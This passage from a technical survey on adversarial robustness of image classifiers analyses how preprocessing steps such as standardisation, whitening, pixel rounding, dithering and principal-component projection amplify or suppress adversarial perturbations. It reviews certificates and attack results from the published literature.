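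For small perturbations, standardisation removes any part that only shifts the brightness or rescales the contrast and multiplies the rest by 1/s, where s is the image's standard deviation. The largest gain in L2 is therefore 1/s. In L-infinity the gain can be at least twice as high. If an attacker raises one pixel by ε and lowers all the others by ε, the mean falls by almost ε, so that pixel's standardised value rises by about 2ε/s.

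Larger perturbations increase the image's standard deviation, s, which reduces their gain. For random noise, *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising* (2026) approximates the variance of the noisy image as the variance of the clean image plus that of the noise. Standardisation divides the noise by the square root of this total. If an attacker changes every pixel of the hazy image by 8/255 in a pattern unrelated to the picture, the image's standard deviation rises from 0.05 to about 0.059, so the gain on the pattern is about 17.

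A designer can also limit the gain by setting a floor under the standard deviation, and a higher floor gives a tighter limit. Ma's normalisation, which used fixed values for each channel, had a floor of 0.000001, which prevents division by zero but would still allow a gain of a million. *Sphere Encoder 2* (2026) standardises the features inside a network with a floor of one tenth of the median channel's standard deviation, so no channel can have more than ten times the median channel's gain.

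Unlike fixed normalisation, standardising each image makes the required budget for a given picture proportional to its contrast. Multiplying the contrast by a positive number a and shifting the brightness does not change g(x), so the system gives the same answer. Every perturbation that changes the answer on the original image has a counterpart a times as large that changes it on the altered one, so the required budget is exactly a times as large, leaving aside any floor and the limits on pixel values. If an image with a standard deviation of 0.25 has a required budget of 0.020, the same picture at a fifth of the contrast has a required budget of 0.004, about one brightness level.

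Whether this counts as a weakness depends on how the network would perform without standardisation, since it might then misclassify the faint picture even without an attack. Faint pictures of different classes are also closer together than vivid ones, so by the ceiling argument no classifier can protect them against budgets as large as those for vivid pictures.

The R/L rule gives this preprocessor a certified radius of zero, because the gain has no upper limit for nearly uniform images. The geometry allows a much better certificate in L2. Standardisation places every image of d values on a sphere of radius √d. A perturbation of length r can turn the centred image, whose length is s√d, by an angle whose sine is at most r/(s√d). If the network has a certified radius R at g(x), with R no larger than √(2d), the system therefore has a certified radius of

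s · R · √(1 − R²/(4d)).

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the square root is almost exactly 1 when R is 0.50. The certified radius is then 0.025 for the hazy image and 0.125 for the image with a standard deviation of 0.25.

### Histogram equalisation

Histogram equalisation replaces each pixel's brightness with the share of pixels that are no brighter. This spreads crowded brightness levels apart, so the gain is higher at more crowded levels. The gain is about 1 if an image's brightness values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and about 10 if they are spread evenly over a band 0.1 wide.

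Amplification is worse in large uniform areas. Suppose half of the pixels in an image have the same grey value, a quarter are darker and a quarter are brighter. Histogram equalisation maps the grey pixels to 0.75. If an attacker lowers half of the grey pixels by one brightness level (1/255), equalisation maps those pixels to 0.50 instead, a change of about 64 levels.

*Adversarial Examples Detection with Enhanced Image Difference Features* (2023) uses this amplification deliberately, equalising small areas of an image separately to make faint adversarial patterns easier for a detector to recognise. Such a step may also enlarge the perturbation that reaches an ordinary classifier.

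Equalisation can still make learning easier by removing differences in lighting. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) tests this on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs taken in widely varying light. The defence splits the training images into groups, trains a classifier on each and takes a vote, which gives a certificate against attackers who tamper with the training data. With 50 groups, equalisation raised clean accuracy by 2.64% and certified robustness by 3 altered training images. The benefit was greater with 100 groups, probably because each classifier had fewer images from which to learn how lighting varies. These certificates do not cover attackers who perturb the image at test time.

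### Whitening

Whitening rescales directions in the space of images instead of channels. Principal component analysis finds a set of perpendicular directions, called principal components, and orders them by how much the training images vary along them. Whitening divides an image's coefficient along each component by √λ, where λ is the variance along that component. ZCA whitening, a variant, then rotates the result back into pixels. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates with CIFAR-10 that the whitened images keep their spatial and colour structure but have equal variance in all directions.

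Whitening scales each component by 1/√λ, where λ is the variance along that component, so it amplifies perturbations most where the data vary least. A perturbation keeps its size along a component with variance 1 and grows a hundredfold along one with variance 0.0001.

Practitioners often limit this gain by adding a constant to every variance. *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (2023) uses a multiple r of the average variance λ̄, so the gain becomes 1/√(λ + r·λ̄). The researchers set r to 0.1 for some image models and 3.0 for another. If the average variance is 0.01, these settings reduce the hundredfold gain to about 30 and 6.

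Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, observed the amplification in practice. They whitened clean and adversarial images and measured the variance of each image's coefficients on the lowest-variance components (from the 2,500th onwards for CIFAR-10). On three datasets, this variance perfectly separated clean images from those made with the one-step fast gradient sign method. For images made by an iterative attack, the chance that a random adversarial image scored higher than a random clean one was 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and 100% on MNIST.

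MNIST digits have black borders, so some directions have almost no variance, and whitening greatly amplifies even a faint change to the border. This probably explains why Hendrycks and Gimpel found one-step adversarial digits more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average. When they searched for adversarial images with normal-looking coefficients, the search failed on every MNIST digit and on 92% of CIFAR-10 images. They warned that future attacks might still bypass their detectors completely.

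If every variance is positive, a network could undo the whitening, so the amplification alone is not necessarily harmful. The risk comes from training. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* points out that a component with a small variance λ can influence a linear classifier's output only through a large weight, roughly proportional to 1/√λ. If the classifier learns such a weight, an attacker can change its output with a small perturbation along that component.

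The penalty in a support vector machine normally discourages large weights. A raw-space weight of 10 along any component adds ½ · 10², or 50, to the penalty. After whitening, a raw-space weight w along a component with variance λ adds ½λw², so a weight of 10 adds only 0.005 when the variance is 0.0001. Whitening therefore removes most of the penalty for relying on low-variance components, which are the most useful to an attacker.

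The researchers also tested the reverse operation, anti-whitening, which multiplies each coefficient by λ^(c/2) for some positive c, so that the classifier needs even larger learned weights to use a low-variance component. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on MNIST and attacked the whole system, including the anti-whitening step, with a one-step L2 gradient attack. With c = 2, the attack success rate fell from 41.42% to 17.06% at a budget of 1.0 and from 72.42% to 34.42% at a budget of 1.5. Clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 97.47% to 97.32%.

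Since a network's first layer could have learned the same linear step, the improvement must come from how the step changed training. However, the one-step attack was weak. On the network without anti-whitening, it succeeded on 41.42% of images at a budget of 1.0, while a stronger iterative attack succeeded on about 65%. The researchers did not report the stronger attack's success rate against anti-whitening. They also did not test ordinary whitening, so the experiment supports the explanation about low-variance components but does not measure how much whitening reduces robustness.

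## Rounding pixel values to fewer levels

A network can undo normalisation or whitening, but it cannot undo rounding, which maps many different brightness values to the same one. For pixel values between 0 and 1 and k evenly spaced levels, the step between levels is Δ = 1/(k−1). The preprocessor applies

g(x) = Δ · ⌊x/Δ + ½⌋

to every value in the image separately, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. With k = 256, an 8-bit image stays as it is. With k = 2, every value becomes 0 or 1.

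Xu, Evans and Qi proposed rounding as a defence in *Feature Squeezing* (2017). They suspected that common image formats record more shades than a classifier needs, and that removing the surplus would give attackers fewer opportunities without reducing the classifier's accuracy. They used rounding mainly for detection. The system classifies both the original and the rounded image, and rejects the input if the two predictions differ too much. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), they acknowledged that squeezing alone is not a reliable defence and might fail against an attacker who knows about it. They also found rounding less effective against attacks that change a few pixels by a lot, since a large change easily reaches another level.

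### Which pixels can change level

The output of rounding changes only at the bin edges, which lie halfway between neighbouring levels. If a pixel is further than ε from every edge, rounding removes any perturbation within the budget. If it is closer, the attacker can push it across the edge, which changes its rounded value by a whole step Δ, however small the push.

With k = 8, the step is 1/7 and there are seven edges. At a budget of 8/255, each edge has a strip of vulnerable values 16/255 wide, so the seven strips cover 112/255 of the brightness range. If pixel values are spread evenly over that range, an attacker can push about 44% of them across an edge. The rounded values of those pixels change by 1/7, or about 36 brightness levels, about 4.5 times the budget, while the rounded values of the other 56% stay the same.

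More generally, if pixel values are evenly spread, the share an attacker can flip is 2ε/Δ when ε is at most Δ/2, and each flipped pixel moves by a full step Δ, or Δ/ε times the budget. Coarser rounding therefore lets the attacker flip fewer pixels but moves each one further. At the same budget of 8/255, rounding to two levels leaves only about 6% of pixels vulnerable, but each can move by 32 times the budget. With 32 levels, every pixel is close enough to an edge between levels to flip.

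A pixel that starts exactly on a level is half a step from the nearest edge, so if all the inputs start on levels, rounding erases every L-infinity perturbation smaller than Δ/2. *Quantum Parity Representations* (Kim, Knitter and colleagues, 2026) uses this guarantee for binary inputs, where Δ is 1 and the limit is 0.5. Its classifiers rely on parity features, which equal +1 or −1 depending on whether a selected group of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. Without rounding, the fast gradient sign method could sharply reduce the classifiers' accuracy. With rounding, accuracy stayed exactly at its clean level for budgets up to 0.3 and dropped sharply at 0.5, where the guarantee ends.

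Kim and colleagues describe this as a property of how the system accepts inputs, not of the representation it has learned. The same proof would apply to any classifier behind the rounding step, but it covers only attacks that use fractional values. If the bits are answers to yes-or-no questions, the smallest real change is 1, and changing one answer reverses every parity feature that includes it.

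Photographs rarely meet the condition, because only two of the 256 values in an 8-bit image, pure black and pure white, lie exactly on one of eight evenly spaced levels.

### The attacker's average gain

A linear model lets us compare the effect of the perturbations that rounding erases with the effect of those it enlarges. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of pixels, Σ wᵢxᵢ. Without rounding, an attacker can raise the score by ε·|wᵢ| through each pixel, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of adversarial examples.

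With rounding, a pixel contributes only if there is an edge within ε in the useful direction. If pixel values spread evenly, the distance to the next edge in that direction is equally likely to be anything from 0 to Δ, leaving aside the ends of the brightness range. For ε below Δ, the attacker therefore reaches the edge with probability ε/Δ and gains Δ·|wᵢ| if so. The expected gain is

(ε/Δ) · Δ · |wᵢ| = ε·|wᵢ|,

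exactly what it was without rounding. In the example with eight levels, about 22% of pixels jump by 4.5 times the budget in the useful direction. Another 22% could also flip, but only in the direction that lowers the score.

Over a whole image, the differences between pixels mostly cancel out. For 3,072 independent values with equal weights, the standard deviation of the total gain is about 3% of its mean. In this model, rounding hardly changes the required budget.

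Rounding enlarges the effective perturbation in the L2 norm. The average squared change per pixel is (ε/Δ)·Δ² = εΔ, compared with ε² without rounding, so the L2 length grows by a factor of √(Δ/ε), or about 2.1 in the example. A network that tolerates perturbations only up to a certain L2 length may therefore do worse with rounding, even though a linear score would change only as much as it would without rounding.

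These results depend on pixel values being evenly spread. If most values lie close to levels, few can be pushed across an edge, and rounding erases nearly the whole perturbation. This happens with MNIST digits, where most pixels are almost black or almost white. With two levels and a budget of 0.3, only values between 0.2 and 0.8 can flip. Rounding can instead amplify the perturbation when values gather near an edge. If every pixel of a grey wall has the value 0.495, raising all of them by 0.01 turns the rounded wall from black to white.

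### Amplification inside a network

Lin, Gan and Han (2019) found in *Defensive Quantization* that rounding can amplify perturbations, but they rounded the network's hidden activations, not the pixels. Activations are the numbers each layer passes to the next, and hardware often stores them with few bits to save computation.

An experiment on 128 CIFAR-10 images compared the activations after the first convolutional layer for the clean and attacked versions. Rounding the activations to 3 bits reduced the relative L2 difference when the attacker's budget was small and increased it when the budget exceeded 3/255. If the activations were evenly spread, rounding would on average increase the L2 difference for any change smaller than the gap between rounding levels. The reduction at small budgets therefore suggests that many activations were close to one of these levels, most likely zero.

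Networks with rounded activations were also easier to fool. Under a one-step attack at 8/255, an ordinary network classified 39.3% of images correctly at full precision, 30.2% with 5-bit activations and 14.1% with 3-bit activations. Lin and colleagues explain that a perturbation grows as it passes through the layers, until it is large enough to push activations into different rounding bins.

Their remedy was a training penalty that keeps the weight matrices nearly orthogonal, so that each layer has a Lipschitz constant of about 1 and the perturbation stays small. With a strong penalty, the 5-bit network reached 51.8% accuracy under the one-step attack. The benefit was far smaller under projected gradient descent. With perturbations of up to 8/255, an ordinarily trained network had 1% accuracy, and adding the penalty and 1-bit activations raised this to 4%.

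A test by Lin and colleagues gave little support to rounding pixels as a defence, although they regarded it as effective and contrasted it with rounding activations. They reduced CIFAR-10 images to 5 bits per colour channel, applied a small median filter, and attacked with projected gradient descent. Accuracy was 64%, 2% and 0% at perturbation budgets of 2/255, 8/255 and 16/255, compared with 56%, 1% and 0% for an ordinary network.

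### A certificate that lists every reachable image

Rounding has no finite gain, so the R/L rule cannot certify it. Against an L-infinity attacker, however, the reachable set is every combination of the levels that individual pixels can reach. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) uses this to derive a certificate. It calls the permitted pixel values codes, which need not be evenly spaced.

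For each pixel, the procedure finds the distance d to the nearest code and lists every code closer than d + 2ε. An attacker can move the pixel by at most ε, so the pixel stays within d + ε of its original code and at least d + ε from every unlisted code. An unlisted code therefore cannot become the nearest, except in an exact tie.

The procedure then runs the network on every image that has one of the listed codes at each pixel. If the network labels them all correctly, no perturbation within the budget can cause an error.

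Suppose the codes are 0 and 1 and the budget is 0.10. For a pixel at 0.30, d is 0.30 and the cut-off is 0.50. Code 1 is 0.70 away, so it is not on the list. For a pixel at 0.45, the cut-off is 0.65 and code 1 is 0.55 away, so both codes are on the list. An image with ten such pixels requires 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs of the network.

With two codes, the list contains exactly the codes that the pixel can reach, so any misclassified combination is a real adversarial example. With more codes, the list can include some that the pixel cannot reach. For example, if the codes are 0.10 apart, the budget is 0.06 and a pixel lies 0.04 above one code, the list includes the next code down, which is 0.14 from the pixel, even though the attacker would have to move the pixel by 0.09 to reach it. Any certificate is still valid in such cases, but certification requires more runs and may fail on a combination that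 no attacker can produce.

Chen and colleagues applied the method with two codes to the 10,000 MNIST test images. To limit the computation, they gave up on any image with too many flippable pixels.

| Budget ε | Flippable pixels allowed | Certified | Misclassified combination found | Too many to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 30 | 97.43% | 2.14% | 0.43% |
| 0.10 | 30 | 96.43% | 2.27% | 1.30% |
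| 0.15 | 26 | 69.01% | 1.81% | 29.18% |
| 0.20 | 25 | 24.96% | 0.66% | 74.38% |
| 0.30 | 25 | 4.31% | 0.02% | 95.67% |

At a budget of 0.10, the method determines for almost every image whether an attack can cause an error, so the true robust accuracy on this test set is between 96.43% and 97.73%. Chen and colleagues report that the best certified accuracy of any earlier method at that budget was 94.18%. For new digits from the same source, they subtract a statistical allowance and get a lower bound of 94.97% with 99% confidence.

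The collapse at larger budgets occurs mostly because there are too many combinations to check. Part of the fall between 0.10 and 0.15 comes from lowering the limit on combinations from 2³⁰ (about a billion) to 2²⁶ (about 67 million). At 0.30, the method found a misclassified combination for only 0.02% of the digits. At the same budget, an adversarially trained network kept 97.24% accuracy against an attack that took the rounding into account. The true robust accuracy could be anywhere between 4.31% and 97.24%.

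### When checking every combination is practical

When a network has few inputs, running it on every possible rounded input takes very little time. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, placed a rounding layer in front of a network that advises aircraft how to avoid a collision. The network has five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and rounding leaves only 860,672 possible combinations of their values. Running a network with seven hidden layers on all of them took 0.87 seconds.

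One safety rule requires the network to advise a strong left turn in certain encounters, and only 60 combinations meet its conditions. Checking them took 0.002 seconds, whereas a verifier that analysed the network's internal calculations took 171 seconds. Enumeration also works directly on the program the aircraft would use, so it accounts for the small numerical errors that many verifiers ignore.

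For images, a search can replace the full list. In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020), the rounding step is 2ε, twice the attacker's budget. By the formula above, the vulnerable share is 100%, so rounding blocks almost none of the attacker's changes. Rounding still simplifies the proof, because each pixel can take only about two levels, which one yes-or-no variable can represent.

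A SAT solver looks for values of true/false variables that satisfy a set of logical conditions. Here it searches for a combination that the network misclassifies. When it reaches a contradiction, it works out which choices caused the contradiction and rules out every combination that contains them. The network must be easy to express in logic, so the researchers used networks with binary activations and weights restricted to −1, 0 and 1. They obtained exact answers for MNIST and CIFAR-10, between 338 and 2,440 times faster than an exact verifier for ordinary networks of the same architecture.

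### A five-fold gain for well-separated pixels

Chen and colleagues also prove that rounding works when pixel values form well-separated clusters. They assume that every pixel is one of a few true colours, which are at least Γ apart, plus noise of at most Γ/8.

The defender has to estimate the true colours from the training images. An algorithm picks the most common pixel value as the first code, removes all pixels close to it, and repeats until it has enough codes. If there are enough training pixels, then with high probability every code lies within a small distance ν of its true colour. If ν is below Γ/16, the theorem guarantees that an attacker with a budget of up to 5ν cannot change any pixel's code.

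With true colours of 0 and 1 and ν = 0.06, the attacker's budget is 0.30. Noise can raise a pixel whose true colour is 0 to 0.125, and the attacker can raise it further to 0.425. Either code may be off by 0.06, so the pixel is at most 0.485 from its own code and at least 0.515 from the other. Rounding therefore still restores the correct code.

The network after the rounding step therefore never receives the attacker's perturbation. It only has to tolerate codes that are off by up to ν, with the same error for every pixel of a given colour. In exchange, the system resists perturbations five times as large. The factor of five follows from the constants in the assumptions, such as Γ/8 for the noise, so it is not an estimate of the benefit on any real dataset.

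### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues then attacked real systems with BPDA, the smooth-substitute attack that Athalye and colleagues introduced. The table shows results for networks not retrained on rounded images. Ordinary training used clean images only.

| Dataset and training | Budget | Levels | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.3 | 256 | 99.17% | 0.00% |
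| MNIST, ordinary | 0.3 | 2 | 98.76% | 75.39% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.3 | 256 | 98.40% | 92.72% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.3 | 2 | 98.18% | 97.32% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 2/255 | 256 | 95.01% | 4.20% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 2/255 | 8 | 83.66% | 9.12% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 2/255 | 2 | 38.30% | 18.05% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 8/255 | 256 | 87.25% | 45.50% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 8/255 | 8 | 86.51% | 46.80% |
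| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 8/255 | 2 | 74.59% | 34.30% |

On MNIST, rounding to two levels barely reduced clean accuracy and made both networks much harder to attack. On CIFAR-10, rounding to eight levels raised the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy by only 1.3 points, which is consistent with the linear calculation. The ordinary network's robust accuracy rose by about 5 points, but its clean accuracy fell by 11 points.

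Retraining on rounded images helped the ordinary CIFAR-10 network more. With eight levels it reached 92.27% clean and 28.13% robust accuracy, and with two levels it reached 80.38% and 46.44%. The attacker had only a quarter of the budget used against the adversarially trained network, so the 46.44% is not comparable to that network's 45.50% without rounding. Retraining barely changed the adversarially trained network, whose robust accuracy with eight levels went from 46.80% to 46.89%.

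Evenly spaced levels can work poorly for some datasets. If images of one class have values near 0.6 and those of another have values near 1, rounding to 0 or 1 makes the two classes identical. Chen and colleagues therefore also chose colour codes from the training images. With 300 of these codes, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network reached a robust accuracy of 46.90%, about the same as with evenly spaced levels.

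The choice of codes mattered more on Fashion-MNIST. At a budget of 0.1, the adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 71.53%. Rounding to 0 or 1 reduced this to 66.52%, while rounding to two codes chosen by k-medoids, a standard clustering method, raised it to 73.63%.

An earlier paper, *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), showed that an attacker who knows about the rounding can overcome it even on MNIST, given a large enough L2 budget. Its attack repeatedly checked whether the rounded version of the modified image fooled the network. With two levels, it succeeded on every image at an average L2 distance of 3.86, compared with 1.38 without rounding. A distance of 3.86 is enough to push about 60 black pixels past 0.5. Some of the increase is probably because rounding makes larger changes necessary, since MNIST pixels lie far from the rounding threshold, but the distance this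 attack found is not enough to determine how much.

Panda, Chakraborty and Roy (2019) reported much more favourable results in *Discretization based Solutions for Secure Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks*. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with four levels per colour and reported about 79% accuracy against perturbations of both 8/255 and 16/255, close to its clean accuracy of 82%. At 32/255, accuracy fell to 39.6%.

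Panda and colleagues used only the one-step fast gradient sign method, which is a weak attack, especially on a system with rounding. They note that resisting stronger multi-step attacks requires adversarial training. The pattern also raises doubts about whether the attack perturbed ordinary photographs or images that had already been rounded. The plateau ends at 32/255, which is exactly half a step because their four levels were 64 brightness values apart. One would expect this if the attack started from images already on the levels. If it had perturbed the photographs, doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 should have let it move about twice as many pixels to a different level.

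### Why rounding fails on complex images

Chen and colleagues use equivalence classes to explain the difference between MNIST and CIFAR-10. Two images are equivalent if rounding maps them to the same output. The number of classes an attacker can reach is the product, over all pixels, of the number of rounded values the attacker can give each pixel.

In the median MNIST image, about 47 of the 784 pixels could change code. With two codes, this gives 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) reachable outputs, far more than the certificate could check. In the median CIFAR-10 image with 300 colours, there were 300²⁷⁶ (roughly 10⁶⁸⁴) reachable outputs. The colours in CIFAR-10 form no clear clusters, so many pixels lie near the boundary between two codes.

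They argue from the observation that an ordinarily trained network has small misclassified regions close to almost every image. To keep clean accuracy high, the designer needs many codes close together. The attacker can then reach a huge number of rounded images, and the network very likely misclassifies at least one of them. With fewer codes the attacker has fewer images to choose from, but rounding also removes details that the network needs.

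This argument is plausible but not conclusive, because the number of reachable outputs does not determine how the network labels them. The median MNIST digit has trillions of reachable outputs, yet the adversarially trained network resisted the attack on 97% of digits. A large number of reachable outputs is dangerous only if the network is fragile. This fits the CIFAR-10 results, where the adversarially trained network stayed robust when its inputs were rounded but gained almost nothing from the rounding.

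Chen and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with one-pixel images. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into m narrow intervals that belong alternately to two classes. With far fewer than m codes, rounding merges the classes, while with about m codes, a small change is enough to move the pixel to the next code. But by the ceiling argument, no classifier could resist changes of that size on these data, even without rounding. The classes in CIFAR-10 are much further apart, so the example does not show that robustness is impossible there.

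Equivalence classes may also explain a gap in robustness between training and test images. After adversarial retraining on CIFAR-10 images with 50 colours, the network was almost 100% robust on the training images but never more than 50% robust on the test images. Training can correct the labels of the outputs an attacker can reach from the training images, but the outputs reachable from a test image may be quite different.

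### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding represents each pixel value as a row of L binary digits. The jth digit is 1 if the value is greater than j/L, and 0 otherwise. With L = 10, a value of 0.37 becomes 1110000000 and a value of 0.42 becomes 1111000000. As the pixel gets brighter, the ones fill the row like the liquid in a thermometer.

All values above 0.3 and up to 0.4 produce the same row, so the encoding rounds each pixel to one of L levels. The bin edges are at 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and moving a pixel's value across an edge changes exactly one entry. An attacker can therefore reach the same number of different outputs as with ordinary rounding at the same edges.

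With ordinary rounding, the first layer multiplies a pixel's brightness by a single weight, whereas a thermometer code gives each level its own weight, so the layer can respond non-linearly to brightness. The network may learn to ignore some boundaries between levels and react strongly at others.

Buckman and colleagues (2018) reported in *Thermometer Encoding* that thermometer encoding raised accuracy under the strongest white-box attack then known from 50.00% to 79.16% on CIFAR-10 and from 93.20% to 94.30% on MNIST. Athalye and colleagues soon overcame it with BPDA. Chen and colleagues also apply their equivalence-class argument to it, and expect CIFAR-10 to be hard to defend this way.

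### Dithering

Ordinary rounding treats each pixel separately. Floyd–Steinberg dithering scans an image row by row, rounds each pixel to the nearest of K levels, and spreads the rounding error over neighbouring pixels that it has not yet processed. If an area has a uniform brightness of 0.30 and K is 2, ordinary rounding turns it black, while dithering makes about 30% of its pixels white.

Dithering removes the sudden jump for large uniform areas. If an attacker raises a grey area from 0.49 to 0.52, ordinary rounding with two levels turns it from black to white, while dithering only increases the share of white pixels from about 49% to 52%. Dithering also lets broad, smooth perturbations through at roughly their original strength. A change to one pixel can affect the rounding of later ones, so the reachable set is no longer a simple list of combinations and the certificate of Chen and colleagues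 does not apply directly.

In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) applied this step before DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, without retraining the network. Their attacks used a budget of 3/255. The strongest, SIA, averages gradients over randomly resized, rotated and otherwise altered copies of an image, so that the perturbation is more likely to survive preprocessing. The table gives classification accuracy on PascalVOC, a set of photographs of everyday objects. The first attack column shows accuracy under SIA when the attacker doesn't know about the defence, and the second shows the lowest accuracy under several versions of SIA that included rounding.

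| Preprocessing | Clean | SIA, unaware | SIA, informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.89% | 0.39% | – |
| Rounding, 3 levels | 85.85% | 65.66% | – |
| Dithering, 3 levels | 91.74% | 75.23% | 69.33% |
| Dithering, 4 levels | 93.32% | 55.44% | 45.87% |
| Blur alone | 90.83% | 69.72% | 67.37% |
| Dithering, 3 levels, then blur | 90.83% | 79.55% | 77.33% |

Dithering preserved more accuracy than ordinary rounding with the same number of levels, both on clean images and under the unaware attack. With eight levels, dithering alone left only 6.42% accuracy under that attack, so the protection depends on using few levels.

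The informed attack was only partly adaptive. At each of 50 steps, it quantised the image with a probability of either 50% or 100% and passed the gradient through the quantisation unchanged. Belousov and colleagues tried five numbers of levels and reported the most damaging combination. Their description of the attack does not include the blur, even though a blur is differentiable and easy to attack through. The small difference between the two attacks on the blurred versions is therefore weak evidence that the combined defence is robust.

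Belousov and colleagues' results also suggest that the attack's gradients worked badly. When the attack quantised the image at every step, accuracy on the undefended network rose from 0.39% to 91.61%, so the attack had become almost ineffective. Against three-level dithering with blur, the weakest of the ten versions they tried was the one that always used three levels, which left accuracy at 89.91%. That version was the closest match to the real defence, and a well-designed adaptive attack should become stronger as its model of the defence becomes more accurate. They attribute the weakness to constant quantisation constraining the gradients too much.

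The figures are therefore upper estimates of robust accuracy, and probably loose ones. A better test would run the complete preprocessing step, including the blur, at every iteration and try several substitutes for the dithering's gradient. Floyd–Steinberg dithering is deterministic, unlike schemes that add noise before rounding, so such an attack could check the deployed system's exact output at each step.

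## Projection, filtering, compression and resizing

Rounding discards fine differences in the brightness of individual pixels, while projection, filtering, compression and resizing discard or weaken patterns that extend over several pixels. A perturbation made entirely of discarded patterns leaves the network's input unchanged, however large the perturbation is, but one made of patterns that the preprocessor keeps still reaches the network.

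### Orthogonal projection

An orthogonal projection keeps the part of an image that can be built from p chosen patterns and removes everything perpendicular to them. Let U be a matrix whose p columns are these patterns, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. For an image x with d values, the p numbers in Uᵀx measure how much of each pattern the image contains, and g(x) = UUᵀx adds the patterns together in those amounts. The patterns are usually the first p principal components of the training images.

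A perturbation δ changes the network's input by UUᵀδ, which has the same L2 length as Uᵀδ. If the network has a certified L2 radius R at g(x), the system gives the same answer for every perturbation in the set

{ δ : ‖Uᵀδ‖ ≤ R }.

This set is a p-dimensional ball extended infinitely along the d − p discarded directions. If the input has three values and g keeps the first two, the set is an infinitely long cylinder. If R is 0.50, the cylinder contains (0.30, 0.40, 100) but not (0.51, 0, 0). The guaranteed L2 radius is still 0.50, because an attacker can put the whole perturbation in the directions that g keeps.

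Random noise is much less efficient. If g keeps 450 of 3,072 directions, projection typically shrinks a random perturbation of length 1 to √(450/3,072) ≈ 0.38. Typical random noise can therefore be about 2.6 times as long as R without leaving the certified set.

If an image already lies in the retained subspace, projection cannot make a given network easier to fool with an L2 perturbation. If a perturbation fools the network through g, its projection is no larger and fools the network without g. As in the earlier two-number example, the attacker needs a larger perturbation if g discards the direction in which the network is easiest to fool. Real photographs lie slightly outside the subspace, so projection changes them a little and may move some closer to a decision boundary.

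The argument fails in L-infinity, because removing some patterns can increase the largest change to any pixel. For example, one projection keeps only the average and the slowest wave of a row of eight pixels that wraps around at the ends. The absolute weights behind each projected pixel add up to 1.46, so the L-infinity gain is 1.46.

### Large volumes and ordinary radii

*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) builds a certified defence on this geometry. Earlier work, starting with the paper that tested anti-whitening, had put principal-component projections in front of classifiers, but without any guarantee for general networks. The certified defence adds random noise to the p numbers in Uᵀx, rebuilds an image from each noisy copy, and classifies the rebuilt images. The randomised smoothing theorem then gives the radius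 R.

The first experiment tested whether the discarded directions matter. On CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, projected gradient descent was restricted to the directions in which the images vary least. The restricted attack was far more successful than random noise of the same size. But to succeed as often as an unrestricted attack, it needed an L-infinity limit about four times as large, so an attacker could fool the network with smaller perturbations by using other directions too.

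The certified set has infinite volume, so Pfrommer and colleagues measured only the part inside the unit cube of valid images. The projection kept 450 components for CIFAR-10 and 150 for SVHN. The volumes below are medians over correctly classified images.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 volume | SVHN accuracy | SVHN volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected smoothing | 85.8% | 10⁻³¹⁷⁵ | 91.4% | 10⁻¹⁵⁷⁸ |
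| Ordinary smoothing | 87.8% | 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ | 92.6% | 10⁻⁴²⁸⁰ |
| Ellipsoids fitted to each image | 87.4% | 10⁻³⁸⁸¹ | 91.2% | 10⁻⁴⁰³¹ |

The figures for ellipsoids are too favourable because Pfrommer and colleagues left out a correction that the method needs for its certificates to be valid. Projected smoothing still produced far larger volumes, though its accuracy was one or two points lower than that of ordinary smoothing.

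Volume in 3,072 dimensions grows with the 3,072nd power of length, so the difference of 1,202 orders of magnitude on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a much smaller difference in radius. A ball with a volume of 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ has a radius of about 0.51, and one with a volume of 10⁻³¹⁷⁵ has a radius of about 1.24. The projected method does not certify a ball of radius 1.24. Its values of R were similar to the radii from ordinary smoothing, so its guarantee against an L2 attacker who uses the retained directions is about the same as that of ordinary smoothing.

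The reported volume also says little about R. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, for any r up to R, the volume is at least

V_p(r) · (1 − 2r − 2t)^(d−p),

where V_p(r) is the volume of a p-dimensional ball of radius r, and t is larger for images whose retained part forces some pixels close to the limits of their range. They report the highest value of this bound. A large r makes the ball bigger but leaves less room in the cube for the discarded directions, so the best choice is the smaller of R and p(1 − 2t)/(2d). On CIFAR-10, the second number is at most 0.073. An image with a certified radius of 0.10 would therefore get the same reported volume if its radius were 1.00.

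### Using the projection to add more noise

A projection can also increase the certified radius. *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (Awasthi, Jain and colleagues, 2020) uses a projection to remove most random noise but little of the image. Noise with standard deviation σ has a length of about σ√d in d dimensions, but only about σ√p after projection onto p dimensions. The designer can therefore multiply σ by up to √(d/p) before the network receives as much noise as it did without projection. In randomised smoothing, a larger σ gives a larger radius if the classifier remains equally accurate on the noisy images.

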